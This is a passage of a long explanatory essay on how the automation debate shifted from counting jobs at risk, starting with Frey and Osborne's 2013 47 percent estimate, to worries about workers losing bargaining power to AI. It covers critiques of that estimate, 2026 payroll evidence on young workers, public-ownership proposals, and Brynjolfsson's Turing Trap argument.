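# How the debate over automation moved from lost jobs to lost human power, 2013 to 2026

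## Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs that follows when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. The British economist John Maynard Keynes described it in the early 1930s, and for most of the time since then the debate has been about income, specifically how many people machines would put out of work and who would get the money the machines made. By 2025, a prominent part of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) had moved to the worry that if AI could do practically all paid work, most people might lose their means of making companies and governments listen to them, even if they received a cheque every month.

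The newer worry depends on the idea of leverage, the power to win concessions by withholding something others need. Workers can withhold their labor by striking. An employer has to negotiate with them if the factory cannot run without them, but mostly does not if machines could quickly replace them. Taxpayers can withhold money, and soldiers their service, so a state that depends on them has a reason to keep them on its side. People also get power from votes and property, but those depend on laws that someone has to enforce.

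In the early 2010s, the debate over automation was about jobs. Unemployment stayed high across the rich countries after the financial crisis of 2008, and some economists suspected that computers were a cause. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) that innovation was speeding up and that software was making workers redundant well outside the factory. Driverless cars were the favourite example. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had argued that programmers were unlikely to discover the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center were also using IBM's Watson computer to help with diagnosis and treatment plans.

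In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", their word for automation by computer-controlled equipment.

### How they got to 47 percent

Economists at the time mostly sorted work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and which computers can therefore do, and non-routine tasks, which they cannot. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had broken this scheme. Given enough data, they argued, a computer could find the pattern in almost any task, and only a few engineering bottlenecks stood in the way. They wrote the economy's output as

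$Q = (L_S + C)^{1-\beta} L_{NS}^{\beta}$

where $C$ is computer capital, $L_S$ is labour in tasks that computers can take over, $L_{NS}$ is labour in tasks that they cannot, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The plus sign makes computers a substitute for the susceptible kind of labour: a unit of one replaces a unit of the other. The multiplication makes them a complement to everything else, so that cheaper computing raises the value of an hour spent on a task computers can't do. As the price of computing falls, workers leave the susceptible tasks for the safe ones. This works only while there are safe ones to go to. If $\beta$ were zero, all labour would compete directly with a machine whose price keeps dropping.

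To find out which jobs were safe, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. After merging some entries and dropping those without data, they had 702 occupations covering 138.44 million jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each occupation's description and task list, then gave it a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 occupations that got a 1, among them cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants. Surgeons, clergy, plumbers and fashion designers were among those that got a 0.

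For the other 632 occupations they needed something measurable, and they chose nine O\*NET variables to stand for three bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variables |
| --- | --- |
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

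Most of these are scores for the level of ability a job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb scores low, packing oranges into crates quickly scores in the middle, and open-heart surgery scores high.

Frey and Osborne used a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to link the nine variables to the 70 labels. It assigns each occupation a hidden "automatability" value $f$ and converts that into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Logistic regression would make $f$ a weighted sum of the nine variables, whereas a Gaussian process considers many smooth curves and gives more weight to those that fit the labels. As a result, occupations with similar scores get similar probabilities, and an occupation unlike any in the labelled set gets a probability closer to one half. Frey and Osborne tested the model 100 times by hiding half of the labels and predicting them from the rest.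 On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.894, against 0.827 for the logistic version. The score is good, but it measures agreement with the people who labelled the occupations, and nobody in 2013 could check whether their judgements about automation were right.

Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. Forty-seven percent of employment, or about 65 million of 138.44 million jobs, fell in the high group, 19 percent in the middle and 33 percent in the low group. The high group included most work in transport, logistics, office support and production, along with a surprising amount of sales and service work. Management, teaching, health care, science and the arts were mostly in the low group, and risk generally fell as wages and education rose.

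Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could do 65 million jobs "from a technological capabilities point of view", not that 65 million people would lose their jobs. They left the period open ("perhaps a decade or two") and did not model whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker or whether the law would permit it. Economists distinguish a destruction effect, in which technology displaces workers, from a capitalisation effect, in which firms move into the newly productive industries and hire. Historically, the capitalisation effect has been larger. Frey and Osborne said they had measured only the destruction effect, so the 65 million does not account for new jobs. Readers had some excuse for taking the figure as a prediction, though, because Frey and Osborne also wrote that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

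### Objections to the number

The best-known challenge was *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a study commissioned by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that workers in the same occupation do different tasks. They used PIAAC, an international survey that asks workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks and characteristics of American respondents, then used that relationship to predict the probability that each person's job could be automated. Only 9 percent of US workers had a probability above 0.7. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, with national figures ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

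Their examples are weaker than they first appear, because dealing with people doesn't by itself protect a job. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, yet only 24 percent of those clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92 percent chance, and only 4 percent of them work with neither. But Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that self-service machines had largely replaced cashiers, who meet customers all day.

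Treating 9 percent as the corrected value would therefore be a mistake. Both estimates rest on the same 70 hand labels. In *Automation and the future of work*, a reply to their critics, Osborne and Frey (2018) objected that the 9 percent model also used workers' sex, education and income, so that a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi would count as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven one for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers differ enough from one another to explain such a large gap, and expected firms to simplify tasks to suit the machines. Coelli and Borland, who were not defending the 47 percent estimate, doubted too that differences between workers in the same occupation explained the lower figure. The survey data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurs the differences between occupations. This pulls the probabilities towards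 the middle, leaving few workers above 0.7.

The original estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off. When Coelli and Borland recomputed it for employees only, 48 percent of jobs had an automation probability above 0.7. The share was 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9. Nothing in the method favours one of these cut-offs over the others.

Their more serious complaint was about the labels. Workshop participants had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O\*NET lists interviewing staff, advising management and designing accounting systems among their tasks. Participants also had to assume that data was available, although obtaining it is a large part of many skilled jobs. And the predictions contradicted the theory behind them, which treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation, because occupations that demanded more dexterity came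 out as more likely to be automated.

Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with what happened to employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in high-risk occupations and about 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference too small to distinguish confidently from noise. The result was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. Growth was about 6.6 percentage points lower for an occupation at probability 1 than for one at 0. Most of that gap disappeared once they sorted occupations in the older way, by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual. Employment of personal care aides, which Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

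Five years is a short time to test a claim about a decade or two, and Coelli and Borland accepted that the estimate was never meant to match actual employment. But they showed that it added little to a classification economists already had, although Frey and Osborne had called the existing frameworks inadequate.

Osborne and Frey replied in 2018 that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not cover how quickly jobs would be automated. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the study's phrase "relatively soon". They made a better argument from history. Over 40 percent of the workforce was in agriculture in 1900, and less than 2 percent is now, so someone estimating exposure to machines in 1900 might well have reached a similar figure without foreseeing mass unemployment.

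### The estimate in 2026

Frey and Osborne expected automation in two waves. Transport, office and production work would go first. Progress would then slow as work requiring dexterity was gradually automated, and creative and social work would follow only after engineers solved much harder problems. Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in imitating human conversation, had so far failed to convince the judges. Frey still held this view in 2019, when he recommended in the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* that schools concentrate on creative thinking and social skills, where he expected people to keep their advantage.

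Generative AI reached much of that work early. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine years after the paper, and generative AI was soon drafting prose, illustrating, programming and holding conversations with customers. Frey and Osborne correctly foresaw that large collections of code would let algorithms learn to write programs, but they put the arts, science and engineering among the safest fields. Their idea that social intelligence would be one bottleneck to automation has not held up well. Talking to people through a screen has proved much easier to automate than helping someone out of bed. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, home health aides aged 22 to 25 show larger employment gains than older aides.

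The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US firms, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. They found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

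Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do the task for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work.

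It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. In their summary of the findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices. They call the results descriptive and do not claim to estimate a causal effect.

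Government records support the same conclusion. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. This evidence has a similar weakness, because some of those trends may have started before ChatGPT, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*.

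In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published a wider estimate, which Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. The two groups calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend of 2005 to 2019 would imply. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too the missing workers were mostly people who had never been hired. The researchers named AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, but a shortfall measured from a trend line cannot show how much each contributed. Its size also depends heavily on the trend chosen. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 for a set of office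 industries and got a gap of roughly 3 million.

These figures don't show whether 47 percent was right. They concern language models, which expose a different set of occupations from those Frey and Osborne marked as high-risk, and it is hard to refute an estimate of what machines could do with employment data. But the 2013 ranking has been a poor guide to who would feel automation first. It pointed to low-paid workers with little schooling, while the clearest early signs of trouble have appeared among young people entering office work.

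### The balance of power

Frey and Osborne wrote about power in the history that precedes their estimate. In 1589 William Lee invented a machine for knitting stockings and went to London for a patent. Elizabeth I refused him, saying it would make beggars of her subjects, and the hosiers' guilds, the craftsmen's associations that controlled the trade, opposed him so fiercely that he had to leave the country. By the eighteenth century the guilds had lost their political influence and property owners dominated Parliament, which in 1769 made destroying machinery punishable by death. When the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines, rioted between 1811 and 1816, the government sent 12,000 men against them. Frey and Osborne concluded that the balance between protecting jobs and adopting machines largely reflects "the balance of power in society" and how people share the gains.

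Frey and Osborne's second reason why resistance faded was that consumers and unskilled factory workers largely gained from the machines. By one estimate they cite, though, real wages stagnated for the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Skilled artisans lost their leverage when the new factories replaced them, but the factories needed many unskilled workers to run the equipment, and those workers could still withhold their labor.

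The estimate's nine variables describe what a job demands of a worker, and none of them represents unions, employers or parliaments. Frey and Osborne list political activism among the limitations, as something that might slow computerisation, but they declined to predict it. They did not examine how automation might affect workers' ability to resist.

Yet a measure of what machines could do may be more directly relevant to workers' bargaining power than to unemployment. A worker whom a machine could replace at an acceptable price is in a weaker position to ask for a raise, even if the employer never buys the machine. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, also linked hiring to bargaining power in an essay that Irwin and Brown quote, writing that workers in tight job markets have options and can demand better wages and conditions. So far the payroll data show the adjustment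 in hiring and not in base pay, so any loss of bargaining power among people with jobs is not yet visible there. In 2013 Frey and Osborne advised workers to acquire creative and social skills, which assumes that employers will still need people for some work.

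## The Second Machine Age and its authors' trust in ownership, votes and revolt

Creative and social skills protect people only while employers still want those skills from humans. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, the MIT researchers who had written *Race Against the Machine*, thought employers might one day need far fewer people. They were still hopeful, because they believed people could protect themselves in ways that did not depend on having a job.

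### Bounty and spread

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's bestseller *The Second Machine Age* (2014) takes its title from a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines took over work that had needed muscle, and they argued that computers were starting to take over mental work. Software can also spread far more easily than steam engines could. A factory that wanted a second steam engine had to pay for the iron and then keep buying coal. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence pointed out in *New World Order*, an article of the same year, that a digital copy costs almost nothing, is identical to the original and can reach any part of the world almost instantly. A program that does one clerk's job can therefore soon do it in every office.

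Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the gains from digital technology "bounty", meaning more and better goods and services at lower cost, and called the widening gaps between people in income, wealth and prospects "spread". They named three causes of spread.

The first is skill-biased change, in which computers raise demand for abstract work and lower it for routine work. In *Intelligent Machines and Displaced Workers* (Project Syndicate, 2014), a response to the book, the economist Laura Tyson wrote that routine mid-level jobs in the United States had disappeared. Many graduates had taken jobs that less educated people used to do, and those people had moved to lower-level jobs or stopped working.

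Capital's growing share of income is another cause. When firms buy software and robots in place of labour, more income goes to the equipment's owners. Labour's share of US national income averaged 64.3 percent from 1947 to 2000 and fell to 57.8 percent by the third quarter of 2010. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found significant declines in labour's share in 42 of 59 countries, and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, such as computers.

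The last is the superstar market. If everyone can have a copy of the best product, few people will pay for the second best. Fourteen people created the photo-sharing service Instagram and sold it after a year and a half for nearly $750 million. A few months earlier Kodak, which had once employed about 145,000 people, had gone bankrupt. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence expected cheap copying to push down the returns on ordinary capital too, so that the largest rewards would go to people with new ideas.

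For the near term, Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommended conventional remedies: better schools, more infrastructure, more immigration and more help for entrepreneurs. If those proved insufficient, they were willing to consider a basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, but they preferred a negative income tax, which pays people a fraction of the gap between their earnings and a threshold. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone earning $8,000 would receive $6,000 and would still gain from earning more. This incentive mattered to them because they thought work gave people dignity, structure and a community as well as money.

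These remedies either help people earn more or move money to those who earn less, which makes the problem mainly one of distribution. In their article with Spence, Brynjolfsson and McAfee warned that political power often follows economic power and that inequality could undermine democracy. But their answer was public education, health care and retirement security. They treated power as something that money brings, so they expected a fairer division of money to spread power more fairly too.

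### The horse comparison

Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave their fullest discussion of a world that needs little labour a year later, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). They took seriously the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief's 1983 prediction that people would lose their importance in production much as horses had. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960.

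Economists often dismiss fears of mass unemployment as the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistake of thinking that there is a fixed amount of work. They argue that people always want more, so there will always be more to do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied that endless wants do not guarantee jobs. Demand for transport grew enormously during the twentieth century, but this did not keep horses in work, because they were no longer the best way to meet it.

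Brynjolfsson and McAfee still saw reasons why people might do better. The strongest was that people want some things from other people, such as a bartender's hospitality or a coach's encouragement. There were also many things machines could not yet do. No robot in 2015 could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought it unlikely that machines would take over from human labour within a decade. They were right, since payroll data to mid-2026 show no widespread displacement. Their list of human strengths, which included common sense and coming up with useful ideas, has proved less accurate, as has Frey and Osborne's.

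Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not present either reason as permanent. They saw "a real possibility" that demand for human labour would eventually fall short, and for that case they pointed to things people can do that horses could not.

People can own capital, and someone who holds shares in the companies that own the robots has an income even if nobody will hire them. But most people own very little, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledged. They cited Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally has about 5 percent of its wealth, and an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. They therefore suggested a "robot dividend", modelled on Alaska. Since 1976 that state has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays a dividend to every eligible resident each October. In 2014 it paid $1,884, or $7,536 for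 a family of four, which was useful but not enough to live on. Alaska also had an easier task than a country trying to share out the profits of robots would have, because the state was already receiving the oil revenue.

Alaskans voted two to one for the constitutional amendment that created the Alaska Permanent Fund. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected voters elsewhere to protect themselves in similar ways, perhaps by restricting technologies that destroy jobs. "It is voters, not markets, who are picking the minimum wage," they wrote.

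People can also revolt. If enough of them come to feel that their government is indifferent or hostile, they are "unlikely to be so meek" as the horses were. The article's recent examples are Occupy Wall Street and the protests against austerity in Greece.

The three safeguards partly depend on one another. Ownership protects most people only if somebody first redistributes it, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on voters for that. If governments ignore voters, only revolt remains, and the article supports that safeguard least well. It shows that people rise up but gives no example of an uprising that succeeded, and the Luddites, with whom it opens, lost. Later writers argued that votes and revolts themselves have power partly because states need people's labour.

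### Critics who started from power

In *Work in and beyond the Second Machine Age*, written in 2016, Spencer (2017) complained that Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote more about the power of computers than about the power of capital. Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds who draws on Marx, argued that employers decide which technologies get built and how workplaces use them. They choose whatever raises profits, which may mean getting more work out of people without replacing them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had praised online marketplaces for small jobs, such as TaskRabbit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, as innovations that raise the value of human labour. Spencer cited research showing that people on Mechanical Turk did dull work for well below the minimum wage and had no social protection. In Amazon's warehouses, managers used digital devices to monitor each worker's performance.

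He also found the book "oddly silent" about resistance. It advised workers to get an education, but he thought they would share in the gains only if they organised. He wanted stronger legal protection for workers and, eventually, worker-owned firms.

The horse article answers part of this, since people who vote for limits on technology, or who riot, are resisting. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also proposed prizes and financial incentives for inventions that support human labour, so they did not think technology had only one possible course. Their answer is weaker on the workplace. Spencer's examples are people who still have jobs, and a dividend would help them mainly by making it easier to quit. The article's list of safeguards omits unions and strikes. That makes sense for a world in which employers hardly need workers, but in 2015 most workers were still needed and could have used that leverage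 to influence how employers introduced the machines.

Spencer's own reassurance is weak. He thought capitalists would keep employing people even where machines could replace them, because they need workers both as the source of profit and as customers. That may be true of capitalists as a group, but a single firm that replaces its workers saves its whole wage bill and loses only the small part of its sales that came from them, so it has little reason to keep them.

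Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions, made a related argument in a later report with data up to 2023. They argued that employers' power, not technology, had held down American wages since 1979, and that technology had served as an "alibi" for the policies responsible.

Their argument depends on how the labour market works. In the standard competitive model, supply and demand allow only one wage at each level of employment. If the pay of less educated workers falls behind, something must have reduced the demand for them, and computers are an obvious possible cause. But changing jobs can mean a new commute, new childcare and different health insurance, so an employer can pay somewhat less than the competitive wage without losing everyone. A range of wages is then possible at the same level of employment, and where pay ends up in that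 range depends on such things as unions, the minimum wage and how easily people can find other work.

The institute's best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet was transforming business and productivity growth had picked up sharply, yet unemployment was low and wages grew well. Since then productivity has grown slowly by historical standards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines were displacing people faster than before. This seriously weakens *The Second Machine Age* as an explanation of the recent past, because the book uses rising inequality and labour's falling share of income as evidence of technology's effects.

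The institute is less convincing about the future. Its economists argued that governments can always prevent mass joblessness by raising total spending. Their example was a hotel with rooms and staff for 50 parties but only 45 bookings. If more spending fills the last five rooms, the idle staff go back to work. But as the horse comparison shows, the extra guests create very few jobs if robots clean the rooms. The institute allowed that AI might be the exception, but had seen no evidence of it so far.

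### What voters and parliaments have done

Votes can work as Brynjolfsson and McAfee hoped only if people hurt by automation vote for protection and parties offer it. Political scientists have repeatedly found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support right-wing populist parties. Those parties often do not favour more generous welfare, so these voters have not been voting for anything like a robot dividend. According to research that Jacobs (2026) reviews in *What is Work For?*, income support has done little to prevent this shift to the populist right.

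Julian Jacobs, who is affiliated with both the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, suggests that money replaces only part of what people lose. He writes the smallest payment for which someone would willingly give up work as

$T^* = M + \dfrac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}$

where $M$ is the person's pay, $N_W$ is the value of everything else they get from the job, such as purpose, company and status, $N_{NW}$ is how much of that they would have without the job, and $\alpha$ is the value to them of an extra unit of money. For someone who works only for the pay, the fraction is zero and a payment equal to $M$ is enough. For someone who loves the job it may not be.

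In June and July 2026 the polling organisation More in Common, with support from Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. About three-quarters of workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay. A fifth said they would refuse even 120 percent of it. Jacobs concludes that income support may be necessary but not sufficient. His figures favour income support more than that suggests, at least if people would do what they told the pollsters. But among those who accepted an offer, the median was 70 percent of salary, far more than Alaska has ever paid.

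Jacobs found no clear link between expecting AI to take one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This does not establish that the older pattern has ended, because the question about job loss did not single out people with a grievance. Among respondents who valued their work mainly for something other than pay, about half of those who expected AI to replace them also thought it would be good for the supply of work in their industry. Respondents who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were much more pessimistic about its political effects, and in Britain they were more likely to think the system was rigged. A single survey cannot show which belief came first, and most of the Indian respondents were graduates.

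The evidence on what parties offer is clearer. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and sort the responses speakers proposed.

| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
| --- | --- |
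| Encouraging adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including redistribution and basic income | 2.3% |

Compensation, the category closest to a robot dividend, is rarely mentioned. Restrictions on technology, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected voters to demand, come up more often, but the largest topic in that category is copyright and the protection of creative work and media. Just over a quarter of the category concerns safeguards against displacement. Radical-right parties, like the mainstream right, mostly present AI as an opportunity and don't speak up for the exposed workers who support them. Only the radical left consistently treats AI as a threat to workers and asks for limits.

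Public opinion, at least in the United States, seems to be ahead of politicians on regulating AI. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, reports a February 2026 survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Washington has hesitated, she writes, partly because job losses from AI are scattered, unlike the factory closures that devastated whole towns in the Midwest, and because technology companies are major political donors.

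Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected votes to matter most once "many, even most, people see their income from labor recede", and that has not happened, so none of this refutes them. But the early signs give little reason to expect parties to offer protection in advance, and people who wait until most of them have lost their income will have less bargaining power.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The ownership route, by contrast, had become a political issue by the summer of 2026. On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill for an American AI sovereign wealth fund, described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the public a 50 percent stake in each company. The fund could never sell the shares. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of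 the shares' average market value on dividends and on things like housing and health care. Sanders estimated that the first dividends would be about $1,000 a person.

That estimate depends on the companies being very valuable. Paying $1,000 to each of some 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year. If this were the full 5 percent, the fund's shares would have to be worth $6.8 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values OpenAI at $850 billion. Five percent of half of that is about $21 billion, or a little over $60 a person. The fund would own shares in many other companies too, but the money would have to come from their dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

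Other proposals were vaguer or smaller. President Trump said in June that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, though Stan notes that there was no legal mechanism for this. OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give the government 5 percent of their equity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support, and he mentioned accounts that would give everyone some capital.

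Interest in shared ownership from a Republican president, a socialist senator and the heads of two leading AI companies suggests that Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right to see it as politically possible. But Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to get through a Republican Congress, and Sanders said that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections was hampering his talks with their executives. If he is right, the industry's wealth is already an obstacle to shared ownership.

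Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a large stake would have every incentive to keep the companies from failing. The bill rules out bailouts from the fund, but it cannot remove the incentive, because people's dividends would depend on the companies' profits. The same conflict would arise over jobs, because Sanders wants the fund's board to be able to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, and some of those decisions would also make the shares valuable.

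The proposals also differ in how much power they would give the public. A 5 percent holding would bring in money but little control, much as Alaska's dividend gives residents a cheque but no say over the oil companies. Sanders wants voting shares, so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no". A board of seven, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast those votes, so the public would control the companies only as far as it controlled the government.

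## The Turing Trap and the turn from income to bargaining power

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee trusted ownership, votes and, at worst, revolt to protect people who could no longer find work. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) granted that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, even with people whose work was no longer needed. But if those in control of the technology later changed their minds, these people would be in a weak position to stop a change that left them with little or nothing.

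The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to call a machine intelligent if people could not tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thought that researchers had been aiming at imitation ever since, and that the better a machine imitates a worker, the less an employer needs the worker. This could lead to the trap, in which people without power cannot improve their position because doing so requires power.

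### Why being needed gives people power

Brynjolfsson begins by distinguishing automation, in which a machine does what a worker did, from augmentation, in which a machine lets a worker do more, or something new. A bulldozer augments its driver, and an employer will pay that driver far more than someone with a shovel. Jet engines made each pilot much more productive, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. Machines like these complement labour. Their owners still need workers, who can therefore insist on a share of the gains.

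Being needed also spreads power widely, because firms have to rely on what many people know. Nobody can hold in their head more than a small fraction of what it takes to run even a medium-sized business. Much of this knowledge is inalienable, because an employer cannot learn everything an employee knows and the law provides no way to transfer ownership of it. Once an employee's knowledge is in a database or a trained model, however, a company can own it, sell it and combine it with everyone else's.

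Brynjolfsson connected this to the theory of incomplete contracts, developed by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so people bargain over whatever the contract left out, and whoever controls an asset the others need gets better terms. For example, an engineer who is the only person able to diagnose faults in an old power plant can ask for a raise, and the managers will probably listen when she objects to a plan. If the company trains a model on her past diagnoses, she keeps her knowledge but can no longer gain anything by withholding it.

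Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) had already warned in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that bringing scattered information together makes it easier to centralise decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned this argument into a formal model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. The model predicts larger firms and more concentrated industries.

The argument is weaker when applied to governments rather than companies. Brynjolfsson repeated his earlier warning that political power often follows economic power, and his main example was free trade. Economists had recommended opening markets and compensating the people who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not compensate them. This is good evidence that promises of compensation can fail. But the losers still had votes, and Brynjolfsson noted that their anger helped bring in tariffs. The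 example therefore shows that even people with some leverage can wait a long time for compensation, but not what happens to people who have lost their leverage.

### A strike in two economies

In November 2022 Brynjolfsson explained the point more simply in an online conversation with the economist Anton Korinek, which Brookings published as *The Turing Trap* (2022). Workers a company needs can say "if you don't pay me, I'm going to stop working". People living on a basic income can't make that threat, so they have to hope those in power will be generous.

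An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that an economy's output is

$Y = K^{0.4} L^{0.6}$

where $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. If half the workers strike, output falls to $0.5^{0.6} \approx 0.66$ of its previous level, a loss of about 34 percent. If they all strike, it falls to zero. In a competitive market the owners of capital receive 40 percent of whatever the economy produces, so their income falls by the same proportions. They have a strong reason to settle.

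Now suppose that machines are perfect substitutes for people, so total output is what the machines make plus what the workers make. If the workers make 5 percent of it, a strike by half of them cuts output by 2.5 percent, and a strike by all of them cuts it by 5 percent. The owners may lose even less than that, because the missing output is roughly what they would have paid in wages.

The workers in this second economy need not be poor. If it produces 20 times as much as the first, their 5 percent share equals the first economy's entire output. Workers in the first economy received only 60 percent of that output, so total wages are about two-thirds higher in the second (1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67), although workers there can no longer use a general strike as a threat.

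In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result with a full economic model. He assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the work people are paid for. As computing power grows in his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Yet total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, according to the summary of the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Many people might also keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because it is not essential for future growth and the computing power would be more useful elsewhere. People in those jobs would earn a wage but have little to bargain with. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half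 of all workers stopped working, but that with AGI, human skill would no longer do much to raise living standards.

Real strikes are more complicated than either formula. For example, the few technicians who keep the data centres running could do far more damage by striking than their share of output suggests. But everyone else would benefit from that leverage only if the technicians chose to use it for them.

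### How long augmentation can last

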